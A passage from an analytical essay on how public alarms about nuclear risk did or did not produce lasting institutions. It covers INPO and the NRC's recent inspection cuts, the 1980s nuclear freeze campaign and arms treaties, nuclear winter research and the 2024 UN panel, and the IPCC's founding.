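The age of the plants complicates the comparison further. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s and had faults that engineers later corrected, but equipment also tends to need more repairs as it gets old. Several troubled plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry average. INPO probably deserves much of the credit for better training and for spreading lessons between plants, but nobody can say how many of the 28 percentage points came from its work.

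All these figures measure everyday reliability, but people in 1979 feared rare catastrophes. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the accident without another meltdown. If the risk had been one meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would have been only about 2 per cent, and if it had been one in 5,000, about 45 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence that the risk is below one in 1,000, but weak evidence of how far below.

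### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant's management, with little effect. It now escalated, telling the company's leaders that senior management was at fault, not just the operators. The company's president and chairman both left in early 1988.

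Peach Bottom is better evidence that self-policing works well with a regulator behind it than that it works alone. INPO did help to remove two powerful executives, which private associations rarely manage, and its admirers treat the case as proof that it can discipline a member. But its earlier warnings had not changed the company, and its later ones came when the government had already ordered the reactors shut down and they were losing money.

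The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a more worrying case. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction, and leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressure. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the corrosion, which had gone on for years. The NRC had wanted the company to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001, but let it wait until February 2002.

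Afterwards, INPO sent every plant a report on how weak attention to safety had contributed to the failure, and then checked whether plants had followed its recommendations. In 2003, it began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactors of this type. This was a good response, but it came only after the failure. People from similar plants are likely to notice when a colleague departs from normal practice, but they are probably less likely to notice a danger that the whole industry has become used to. In this case, the government's inspectors were no better at noticing it.

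### The case for and against secrecy

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO grade. INPO's members must not circulate its reports outside their own organisations, and they try to keep its documents out of lawsuits. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's consumer group Public Citizen, sued the NRC to obtain INPO reports that the agency held. A federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in 1992, holding that the government could keep commercial information confidential if a company had volunteered it and would not normally publish it.

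Critics object that secrecy protects bad managers and leaves the public to trust an organisation that the industry controls. INPO also has charitable status, on the grounds that it "relieves the burden of government", and that status strengthens the public's claim to know what it finds. The industry replies that managers and operators will admit mistakes only if their admissions cannot reach newspapers, courts or competitors.

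The industry is probably right that publishing grades immediately would make people less frank. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades predict trouble. They can't check, for example, whether INPO gave Davis-Besse a good grade just before the hole was discovered. Publishing grades after ten years would allow such checks, and it probably wouldn't frighten many operators into silence.

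### Chernobyl and the international version

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed operators elsewhere that an accident abroad could hurt them too. In 1989, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also sends teams of peers to inspect plants. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers plants in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China.

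WANO works under harder conditions than INPO. It has no single regulator or insurer behind it, and its members' governments are sometimes enemies. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that several utilities had moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine. WANO is also developing a centre in Shanghai. American export controls have reduced what INPO can share with it. The owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011, was a WANO member. WANO's reviews had concentrated on daily operations, and it added preparation for severe accidents only after the accident at Fukushima.

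### The regulator behind the institute

The NRC also changed its own practices after 1979. It stationed inspectors permanently at the plants, ordered improvements to control rooms and emergency procedures, and paid more attention to small leaks and human error. In April 2000, it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, under which it gives extra attention to plants with worse results.

The NRC is now in the middle of its largest upheaval since Congress separated it from the promotion of nuclear power. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to work more efficiently. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations comprehensively and required the new rules to include fixed deadlines for licences (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).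 The order also called for staff cuts, though it allowed more hiring in areas such as licensing new reactors (Government Executive, 2025).

In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, who called the dismissal illegal. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules and that the president settles any disagreement between them. Three serving officials said the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. That department promotes nuclear power, so the arrangement partly restores the conflict of interest that led to the abolition of the Atomic Energy Commission. The administration's defenders say excessive regulation has stifled the industry for decades, while their critics blame cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. The White House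 reviews have also slowed some rules that the industry wants.

The NRC lost a net total of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most of those who left retired voluntarily. In March 2026, the NRC announced an estimated 38 per cent cut in routine safety inspection hours, but kept at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant (NRC, 2026). *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the cut in security inspection at 50 per cent. NRC staff had proposed a combined engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose one every three years.

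The NRC justifies the cuts by the industry's strong record, and spending fewer hours on procedures that rarely find anything makes some sense. But inspections may be part of the reason for that record. The NRC's argument also resembles the attitude the Kemeny Commission criticised, in which years without public injury had turned a belief that the plants were safe into a conviction. The 2026 cuts are easier to defend than the complacency of 1979, because the NRC now has decades of data and the commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after two years.

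The NRC's rules are changing at the same time. Two senior Democrats on Congress's spending committees counted 27 rulemakings in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. They were particularly concerned about a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". They also asked what evidence would persuade the NRC to restore a safeguard it had removed. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside safety experts to new designs and other important safety questions. Those experts' predecessors had objected to the Detroit reactor in 1956.

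INPO cannot simply fill the gap. Place told Gallier that INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed and that the executive orders had probably made its work more important. But INPO has no power to close a plant, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that its warnings are much more effective when a regulator is willing to close one.

INPO also has less influence over some of the newcomers. It has had little contact with some start-ups, many of which are designing very small reactors, and others want confidentiality agreements before they will talk. Some plan to begin with test reactors authorised by the Department of Energy, and INPO has not decided what its role there should be. These companies compete for investors and have designs to protect, so they have less reason to be open with one another than the utilities had in 1979. Place makes much the same argument to them that persuaded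 the utilities, which is that a serious accident at any nuclear plant, including a newcomer's, would hurt the whole industry.

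## Mass protest without a lasting body: the nuclear freeze campaign

The people who campaigned against the nuclear arms race in the early 1980s did not own the missiles, and nothing they proposed could happen unless two hostile governments agreed to it. The electricity companies, by contrast, could found their own inspection body because the reactors were theirs.

The freeze proposal came from Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts. Several American peace groups already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. As the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told activists in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, a four-page paper published in April 1980, proposed a mutual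 and verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them. Each side would keep the weapons it had, and talks on reductions would follow.

### Easy to support, hard to negotiate

Voters could understand the freeze proposal in one sentence. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) argues that it gave ordinary people a say in a debate that specialists had dominated. Opponents also found it hard to call the proposal unilateral disarmament, since it applied equally to the United States and the Soviet Union.

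A treaty would have needed far more detail than a one-sentence call for a freeze. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a guide to the debate from the mid-1980s, points out that nobody wrote an authoritative, detailed version. Many aircraft and cruise missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so a treaty would have had to ban them, count them or leave a large gap. Old missiles need new parts, so negotiators would have had to define where repair ended and improvement began. The freeze also did not cover air defences, so each side could get better at shooting down bombers that the other was not allowed to modernise. In earlier talks, the two governments had argued at length over whether one type of Soviet aircraft, the Backfire, counted as a heavy bomber.

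Forsberg's supporters replied that a total ban is easier to check than a limit, because any new missile is a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had made the same argument about uranium mines in 1946. The supporters also argued that small-scale cheating would hardly matter when each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. A secret factory that made 100 more would have enlarged an arsenal of 20,000 by half of one per cent. Critics thought that inspectors would need so much access to find small weapons that neither government would admit them. The supporters were probably right that cheating on a dangerous scale would have been hard to hide, but it is hard to believe that anyone could have negotiated the terms of inspection quickly, and the campaign wanted an immediate halt.

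The two sides also disagreed about who was ahead. President Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would preserve. The campaigners thought the two countries were roughly equal, because Soviet strength in land-based missiles offset American strength in submarines and bombers. Their case was weaker in Europe, where about 600 Soviet medium-range missiles could hit America's allies. NATO had no comparable missiles there, and a freeze would have stopped it from deploying any.

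### From town meetings to Central Park

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional associations, and to enter electoral politics only after that. Without waiting, local enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980 and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Reagan on the same day.

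A national campaign followed in March 1981, with its headquarters in St. Louis, deliberately far from the East Coast peace groups. A year later, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June 1982, protesters marched to Central Park in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. Most accounts put the crowd at close to a million, though a photo caption in Cortright's article gives about 750,000. Wittner calls the event the largest political rally in American history up to that time.

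That autumn, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. About a third of the country's electorate could vote on it. In national polls, 74 per cent supported it in April 1982, and an average of 72 per cent did in 1983.

Support for the freeze was less firm than these figures suggest. In March 1982, 43 per cent of respondents to a Newsweek poll had not heard of the campaign. California's voters approved the freeze by only 52 per cent to 48, after its supporters had spent about $2 million on advertisements and its opponents had Charlton Heston speak for them. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) describes the support as wide but not necessarily deep.

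### What Congress passed

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield and their allies in the House introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Cortright writes that this was years earlier than the campaign had intended, and that the campaign had little choice but to go along. The resolution's wording was already softer than Forsberg's, since it asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. On 5 August, the House rejected a version of the resolution by 204 votes to 202 and chose an alternative that put reductions before a freeze.

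The Democrats gained seats in November 1982, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Both sides claimed victory, because opponents had amended the resolution heavily before the vote. It still put the freeze before reductions, but the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a fixed time. It also protected American weapons research and safety improvements. Another change extended the freeze to air defences, which answered one criticism but made a treaty even harder to write.

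The resolution was only advice to the president. The following week, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have banned. The Senate set the freeze aside in October by 58 votes to 40.

In December 1983, the campaign changed strategy and asked Congress to cut off money for particular tests and missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. This would have given the campaign leverage, but the change lost it supporters in Congress, who could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile. Some later work succeeded. Cortright credits a parallel campaign with helping to reduce the planned MX force from 200 missiles to 50, and says that Congress eventually stopped paying for nuclear tests.

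### How the White House answered

Reagan's aides took the campaign seriously. In April 1982, William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be very hard to "totally neutralize" the movement and advised against mocking people whose beliefs had a moral basis.

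By late May, the White House had a group to counter the freeze, led by the communications director, David Gergen, and Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane. McFarlane later told Wittner, who wrote about it in Boston Review, that he had ordered officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Aides also hoped to use the abortion issue to separate Catholic bishops and evangelicals from the rest of the coalition. In November, Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 found that the Soviet Union did not control the movement.

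The administration also offered alternatives. In June 1982, it opened the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and presented deep cuts as better than a freeze. On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the resolution, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield that would rely partly on weapons in space. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze. The reply was clever because it promised Americans protection without having to trust the Soviet Union. Reagan seems to have believed in the shield for its own sake, not only as a tactic.

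The campaign then declined quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. The Soviet government formally proposed a freeze at the United Nations the next month, but Americans hardly noticed. News coverage fell sharply after 1983. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan, who now talked about peace and negotiation, easily beat their candidate, Walter Mondale. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. The combined organisation, now called Peace Action, still campaigns for disarmament.

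Peace Action is a private pressure group. Contrary to Downs's theory, this large alarm left no public institution, most likely because the campaign never asked for one. The atomic scientists had a bill that created a commission, and the biologists asked for an advisory committee. The freeze campaigners wanted an agreement between two governments. They had no draft treaty and proposed no body that Congress could have set up by itself. Their loose network, which avoided hierarchy, was good at organising town meetings but badly placed to draft a proposal and defend it against amendments.

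### Who changed Reagan's course?

Wittner believes that the freeze campaign changed policy, though it founded no lasting body. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, soon after the freeze reached Congress, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, according to his secretary of state, George Shultz, he said that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Congress's reluctance to pay for the MX missile also made a treaty more attractive, since the United States could not match Soviet land-based missiles by building its own.

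Other writers explain the change differently. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson stress Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, which long predated the campaign. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and some historians agree that the military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, and two of his senior colleagues denied this. All these witnesses had reasons to prefer their own version. Wittner supported the freeze, and Cortright took part in the disarmament movement.

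White House records settle part of the dispute. They show that officials feared the campaign, borrowed its language and timed speeches to blunt it, but not that anyone seriously considered a freeze. Peterson, who used the same archive as Maar, concludes that the White House treated the movement as an electoral problem and that Wittner gives it too much credit, because it had lost its influence before Reagan's second term. But the memos both historians rely on come mostly from 1982 and 1983, so they cannot explain why Reagan signed a treaty in 1987.

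That treaty began as the "zero option", an American offer in November 1981 to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The American campaign had little influence on the offer. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* finds that the administration was more worried about European protests until the end of that year. Several officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and some hoped it would. In February 1987, Gorbachev separated the European missiles from the argument over Reagan's missile shield, and told his colleagues this was a response to world opinion. Shultz thought withdrawing the American offer at that point would be "political dynamite".

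Protest therefore seems to have pushed the American government into making an offer it could not later abandon, but the treaty also needed a Soviet leader who would accept it. The European movement probably deserves more of the credit than the American one. Wittner's claim that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s is overstated, because the Trident II, a submarine missile that a freeze would have banned, entered service in 1990. In another respect the results were better than a freeze, which would have left the Soviet missiles in Europe in place.

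### What became of the treaties

| Treaty | Signed | Main terms | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under its counting rules | Expired in December 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each | New START replaced it in 2011 |
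| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, through several changes of government in both countries, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. It also introduced the on-site inspections that Soviet leaders had refused since Baruch's time. But nothing enforced these treaties except each side's fear of what the other would do without them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, after inspections had already stopped.

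Russia offered to keep the main limits after New START expired. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August. By late September there was still no treaty, and the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

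Some of the gains remain. The United States and Russia each have a little over 5,000 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement, a fraction of their 1982 totals. Nothing now stops them from building more. The Arms Control Association (2025) published a statement again calling for a "mutual and verifiable halt" to new nuclear weapons.

In November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", the sentence Reagan had adopted at the height of the freeze campaign. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

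## A scientific warning without a standing panel: nuclear winter

In October 1983, the same month the Senate set the freeze resolution aside, five American scientists announced that a nuclear war could chill much of the planet for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could starve people in countries that no missile had hit.

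Earlier researchers had studied fallout and damage to the ozone layer but had mostly overlooked smoke. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks described how smoke from burning forests would darken the sky after a nuclear war, but they did not calculate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, soon known as TTAPS after their initials, made that calculation. They studied the atmospheres of planets, including dust storms on Mars, and were not weapons experts.

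### From burning cities to failed harvests

Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, break the process into steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Heat from the explosions sets cities alight, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines. If there is plenty of fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides.
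2. Hot air carries the smoke upwards. Rain washes some of it out, but the black soot in the rest absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and may rise further.
3. Some soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Almost no rain falls from there, so the soot can stay for years and spread around the world.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans slowly, and rainfall declines.
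5. Crops fail because of cold, darkness and drought, including in countries far from the war.

The amount of smoke is crucial. Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, put the threshold for severe effects at very roughly 100 million tonnes, released almost at once. His figures for the group's main scenario make it possible to work out the smoke from cities:

| | Area burned | Fuel burned per square metre | Share that becomes smoke | Smoke |
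|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cities | 12,000 sq km | 100 kg | 1.1% | 13 million tonnes |
| Suburbs | 230,000 sq km | 15 kg | 3.6% | 124 million tonnes |

The total of 137 million tonnes is above the threshold, but it would fall below it, to about 75 million tonnes, if only half as much of the suburban fuel became smoke. Nobody could test such assumptions by burning a modern city, and much of the later argument was about them.

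### The 1983 calculation

The TTAPS group used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. Smoke, dust and heat could move up and down in it, but no wind could carry them sideways. The group ran several dozen scenarios, and Sagan presented five of them:

| Targets | Explosive power (megatons) | Explosions | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and military sites (the baseline) | 5,000 | 10,400 | A fifth of the explosive power hits urban or industrial areas |
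| Military sites only | 3,000 | 2,250 | Nothing burns, so only dust blocks the sun |
| 100 city centres | 100 | 1,000 | Only the city centres burn |
| Military sites only, "severe" | 5,000 | 700 | Six times as much fine dust per megaton |
| Cities and military sites, "severe" | 10,000 | 16,160 | The same high dust figure, plus burning city centres |

In the baseline war, the average inland temperature in the Northern Hemisphere fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days. Daylight fell to a few per cent of its usual strength. Even the mildest of the five scenarios temporarily lowered temperatures by around 10°C.

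The most surprising result was that the attack on 100 cities, with less than one per cent of the world's explosive power, also had devastating effects. This result depended partly on the group's assumption that 3.3 per cent of the fuel in those city centres would become smoke, three times the share it had used for city centres in the baseline.

Sagan acknowledged the model's main limitation. He expected winds to reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He also thought the soot might stay up longer than the group had calculated, because it would change the structure of the atmosphere. Critics added that the model ignored important feedbacks and dealt poorly with how rain removes smoke.

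### A magazine article before the journal paper

Sagan was by far the best-known of the five, thanks to his television series *Cosmos*. On 30 October 1983 he described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that more than 10 million Americans received. A public conference in Washington began the next day. Most scientists could not read the calculation until the paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, almost eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

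Sagan drew policy conclusions from the science in an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. He estimated that 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, and he wanted to cut the arsenals below the threshold, which meant removing at least 89 per cent of them. He also argued that a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker within days or weeks.

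Sagan found serious problems with less drastic remedies. The two governments could promise not to aim at cities, but either could change a missile's target within an hour of an inspection. Small, accurate warheads that burrowed underground would cause fewer fires, but they would also be ideal for a surprise attack.

Many scientists resented Sagan for using his fame in this way, and critics accused him of using uncertain science to promote disarmament. Edward Teller, who supported Reagan's missile shield, became Sagan's chief scientific opponent and debated him before Congress. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* suggests that both men emphasised extreme cases, Sagan about the climate and Teller about the Soviet threat.

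Sagan defended the work by saying it had already faced close scrutiny. Almost 100 scientists had attended a conference on it in April 1983, and half a dozen other calculations had supported it. He agreed that apocalyptic predictions needed unusually strong evidence, but thought it wise to plan for the worst unless its probability was extremely small. His prominence also had a practical reason. Three of his co-authors worked at a NASA laboratory whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections to the work.

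Review by colleagues in April was a reasonable safeguard, and the authors admitted large uncertainties. But Sagan went too far when he wrote that there "appears to be no significant disagreement in the conclusions", which made him easy to criticize once other models produced different numbers. The publicity was also less necessary than it seemed, because Congress had held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's paper in September 1982 and the government was already supporting research on the subject.

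### From nuclear winter to "nuclear autumn"

Over the next eight years, more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia took part in eleven comprehensive studies. Three-dimensional models simulated how winds would move the smoke, and researchers gradually added better treatments of rain, snow and ice. Many of the studies found less cooling than TTAPS had. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reappraised the theory in *Foreign Affairs*, and the milder picture became known as "nuclear autumn".

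Later revisions to the nuclear winter estimates weakened the case for human extinction much more than the case for famine. Improved models in the early 1990s still showed land cooling by an average of 10 to 20°C. Sagan had cited an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, and that a drop of one degree would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

Official reviews reached cautious conclusions. The National Academies published a study in 1985, and Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the subject. In its March 1985 report, the department accepted that a nuclear war might affect the climate, but said this "only strengthen[ed]" the existing policy of preventing war through deterrence. Congress asked for a second version in 1986, the same year its own auditors reported on the uncertainties. The United Nations published a study in 1988.

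Research nearly stopped after 1993 and revived in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They also ran a modern climate model with as much smoke as a large American-Soviet war might produce. Michael Mills and colleagues modelled the India-Pakistan scenario again in 2014, and two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, later made their own calculations.

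| Study | War | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | Large, with 150 million tonnes of smoke | Global cooling of 7 to 8°C, lasting for years |
| Toon, Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India and Pakistan | Global cooling of 1.25°C, lasting for years |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India and Pakistan | 1.1°C in the first year, reaching 1.6°C after five |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | India and Pakistan | Modest changes for a few years and no nuclear winter |
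| Lawrence Livermore, 2020 | India and Pakistan | A larger effect than Los Alamos found, but shorter than Mills's group found |

Los Alamos and Mills's group simulated the same war with the same climate model. They disagreed about the fires, particularly about how much fuel would burn and whether firestorms would lift the soot into the stratosphere. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the fire Los Alamos had modelled was not typical of an attack on a crowded city. Better climate models cannot settle this dispute, because it concerns what happens before the smoke reaches the upper atmosphere.

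Congress asked for a new review in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) contains no new modelling and leaves out fallout. It proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's stockpiles allow, and that countries would more plausibly use about half their weapons than all of them. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step, so nobody can precisely estimate the effects of any particular war. It called for a programme in which different groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

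After four decades, then, severe global cooling after a large war remains plausible, and the effect of a regional war is in real dispute.

### What Reagan and Gorbachev said

Both leaders spoke about nuclear winter. In an interview with *The New York Times* in February 1985, Reagan recalled that a volcano had once caused a year without a summer, and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. But he used the theory to justify his missile shield. He had proposed the shield and said that nobody could win a nuclear war before Sagan's article appeared, so the theory probably confirmed what he already believed.

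The evidence is stronger for Gorbachev. In 1988 he told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending the arms race, and in 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. These remarks deserve some weight, though a politician has reason to credit science and conscience rather than economic trouble. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet government was using the theory as propaganda. In 1984 the political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that there was no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence, but that was before Gorbachev took power.

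Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on arms reductions. START I still allowed the two countries 12,000 long-range warheads between them, at least six times Sagan's threshold. Negotiators trying to prevent a nuclear winter would probably have set a lower limit.

### Why no permanent panel followed

Scouras and colleagues think interest faded mainly because the Cold War ended. They also blame the lack of a practical remedy, the mixture of science and politics, and uncertainties that researchers could not resolve. But by their own count, the number of papers had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Better relations between the superpowers may have started the decline, but the other causes must have mattered too. Government interest also did not recover much when the danger of nuclear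 war grew again.

The lack of a practical remedy seems especially important. Sagan's threshold implied enormous cuts that no government could safely make alone, so officials who believed in deterrence had a reason to stress the doubts. Scouras and colleagues observe that experts' views on nuclear winter closely match their views on nuclear weapons. A permanent panel might have helped to separate the two, but the reviewers do not list one among the main recommendations of 1980s scientists, which were more research, fewer weapons, different warheads and a ban on targeting cities.

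In Kingdon's terms, the warning lacked a proposal for a standing panel. The reviews of the 1980s were written on request, and nobody had the job of updating them. In 1988, when the United Nations published its single study of nuclear war, governments also created a climate panel that would report repeatedly. A nuclear panel would have been harder to establish because governments with nuclear weapons would have had little reason to want one. Those governments also hold some of the necessary information, and the National Academies committee needed access to classified material for part of its recent study.

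### A United Nations panel, four decades later

Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new study at the United Nations in 2024. In the disarmament committee, 144 countries voted for it and 30 abstained. France, Russia and Britain voted against, according to the United Nations. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, while the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* says that France and Britain reportedly tried to persuade other NATO members to vote no, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway among the supporters.

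In Riley's *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, the British ambassador explained his government's vote by saying that the world had long known the facts. That is true of blast and burns but not of the effects on climate, about which Los Alamos and Mills's group disagree.

The General Assembly approved the study on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). The resolution created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. Its mandate covers the climate, radiation, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy, over periods from days to decades. The UN Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, who serve in a personal capacity (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The physicist Ana María Cetto chairs the panel, and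 its members include Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory.

Tomonaga, the deputy chair and a survivor of the atomic bombings, told reporters that the panel hoped to show "through the power of science" that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race, according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. A survivor has every right to campaign against these weapons, but it was unwise to announce the most extreme conclusion before the panel had done its work, a complaint critics also made about Sagan.

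The panel planned to meet every three months and divided its research among seven working groups. Cetto reported on its progress to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. A public consultation on the panel's work took place in New York in April 2026, during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Participants asked for regular contact with outside experts (Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026)). The work was still under way in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a long-established scientists' organisation.

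The panel will deliver its report to the General Assembly in 2027. The resolution gives it a legal basis but no power over any government, and its mandate provides for only one report. Unless the Assembly extends that mandate, nobody will be responsible for the next update, as was the case after the UN study of 1988.

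## A scientific panel owned by governments: the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews existing climate research for governments and does not make policy. Governments founded it in 1988, and it has since produced six full reviews and is working on a seventh. Climate and nuclear winter research both depended on uncertain computer models of the atmosphere, so the state of the science cannot explain why only climate change got a permanent panel.

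### From Villach to Washington

In October 1985, scientists met in Villach, Austria, at a workshop organised by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, the UN's weather agency) and an international association of scientific unions. They concluded that in the first half of the 21st century greenhouse gases would warm the planet more than at any time in human history. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, calls this the first international consensus on how serious the problem was. But the scientists, mostly from rich countries, spoke only for themselves, so their conclusions did not commit any government to anything.

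Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just helped bring about a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted to repeat that success with a climate treaty as soon as possible. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, asking for American action. In July 1986, the workshop's three sponsors also set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with two members from each.

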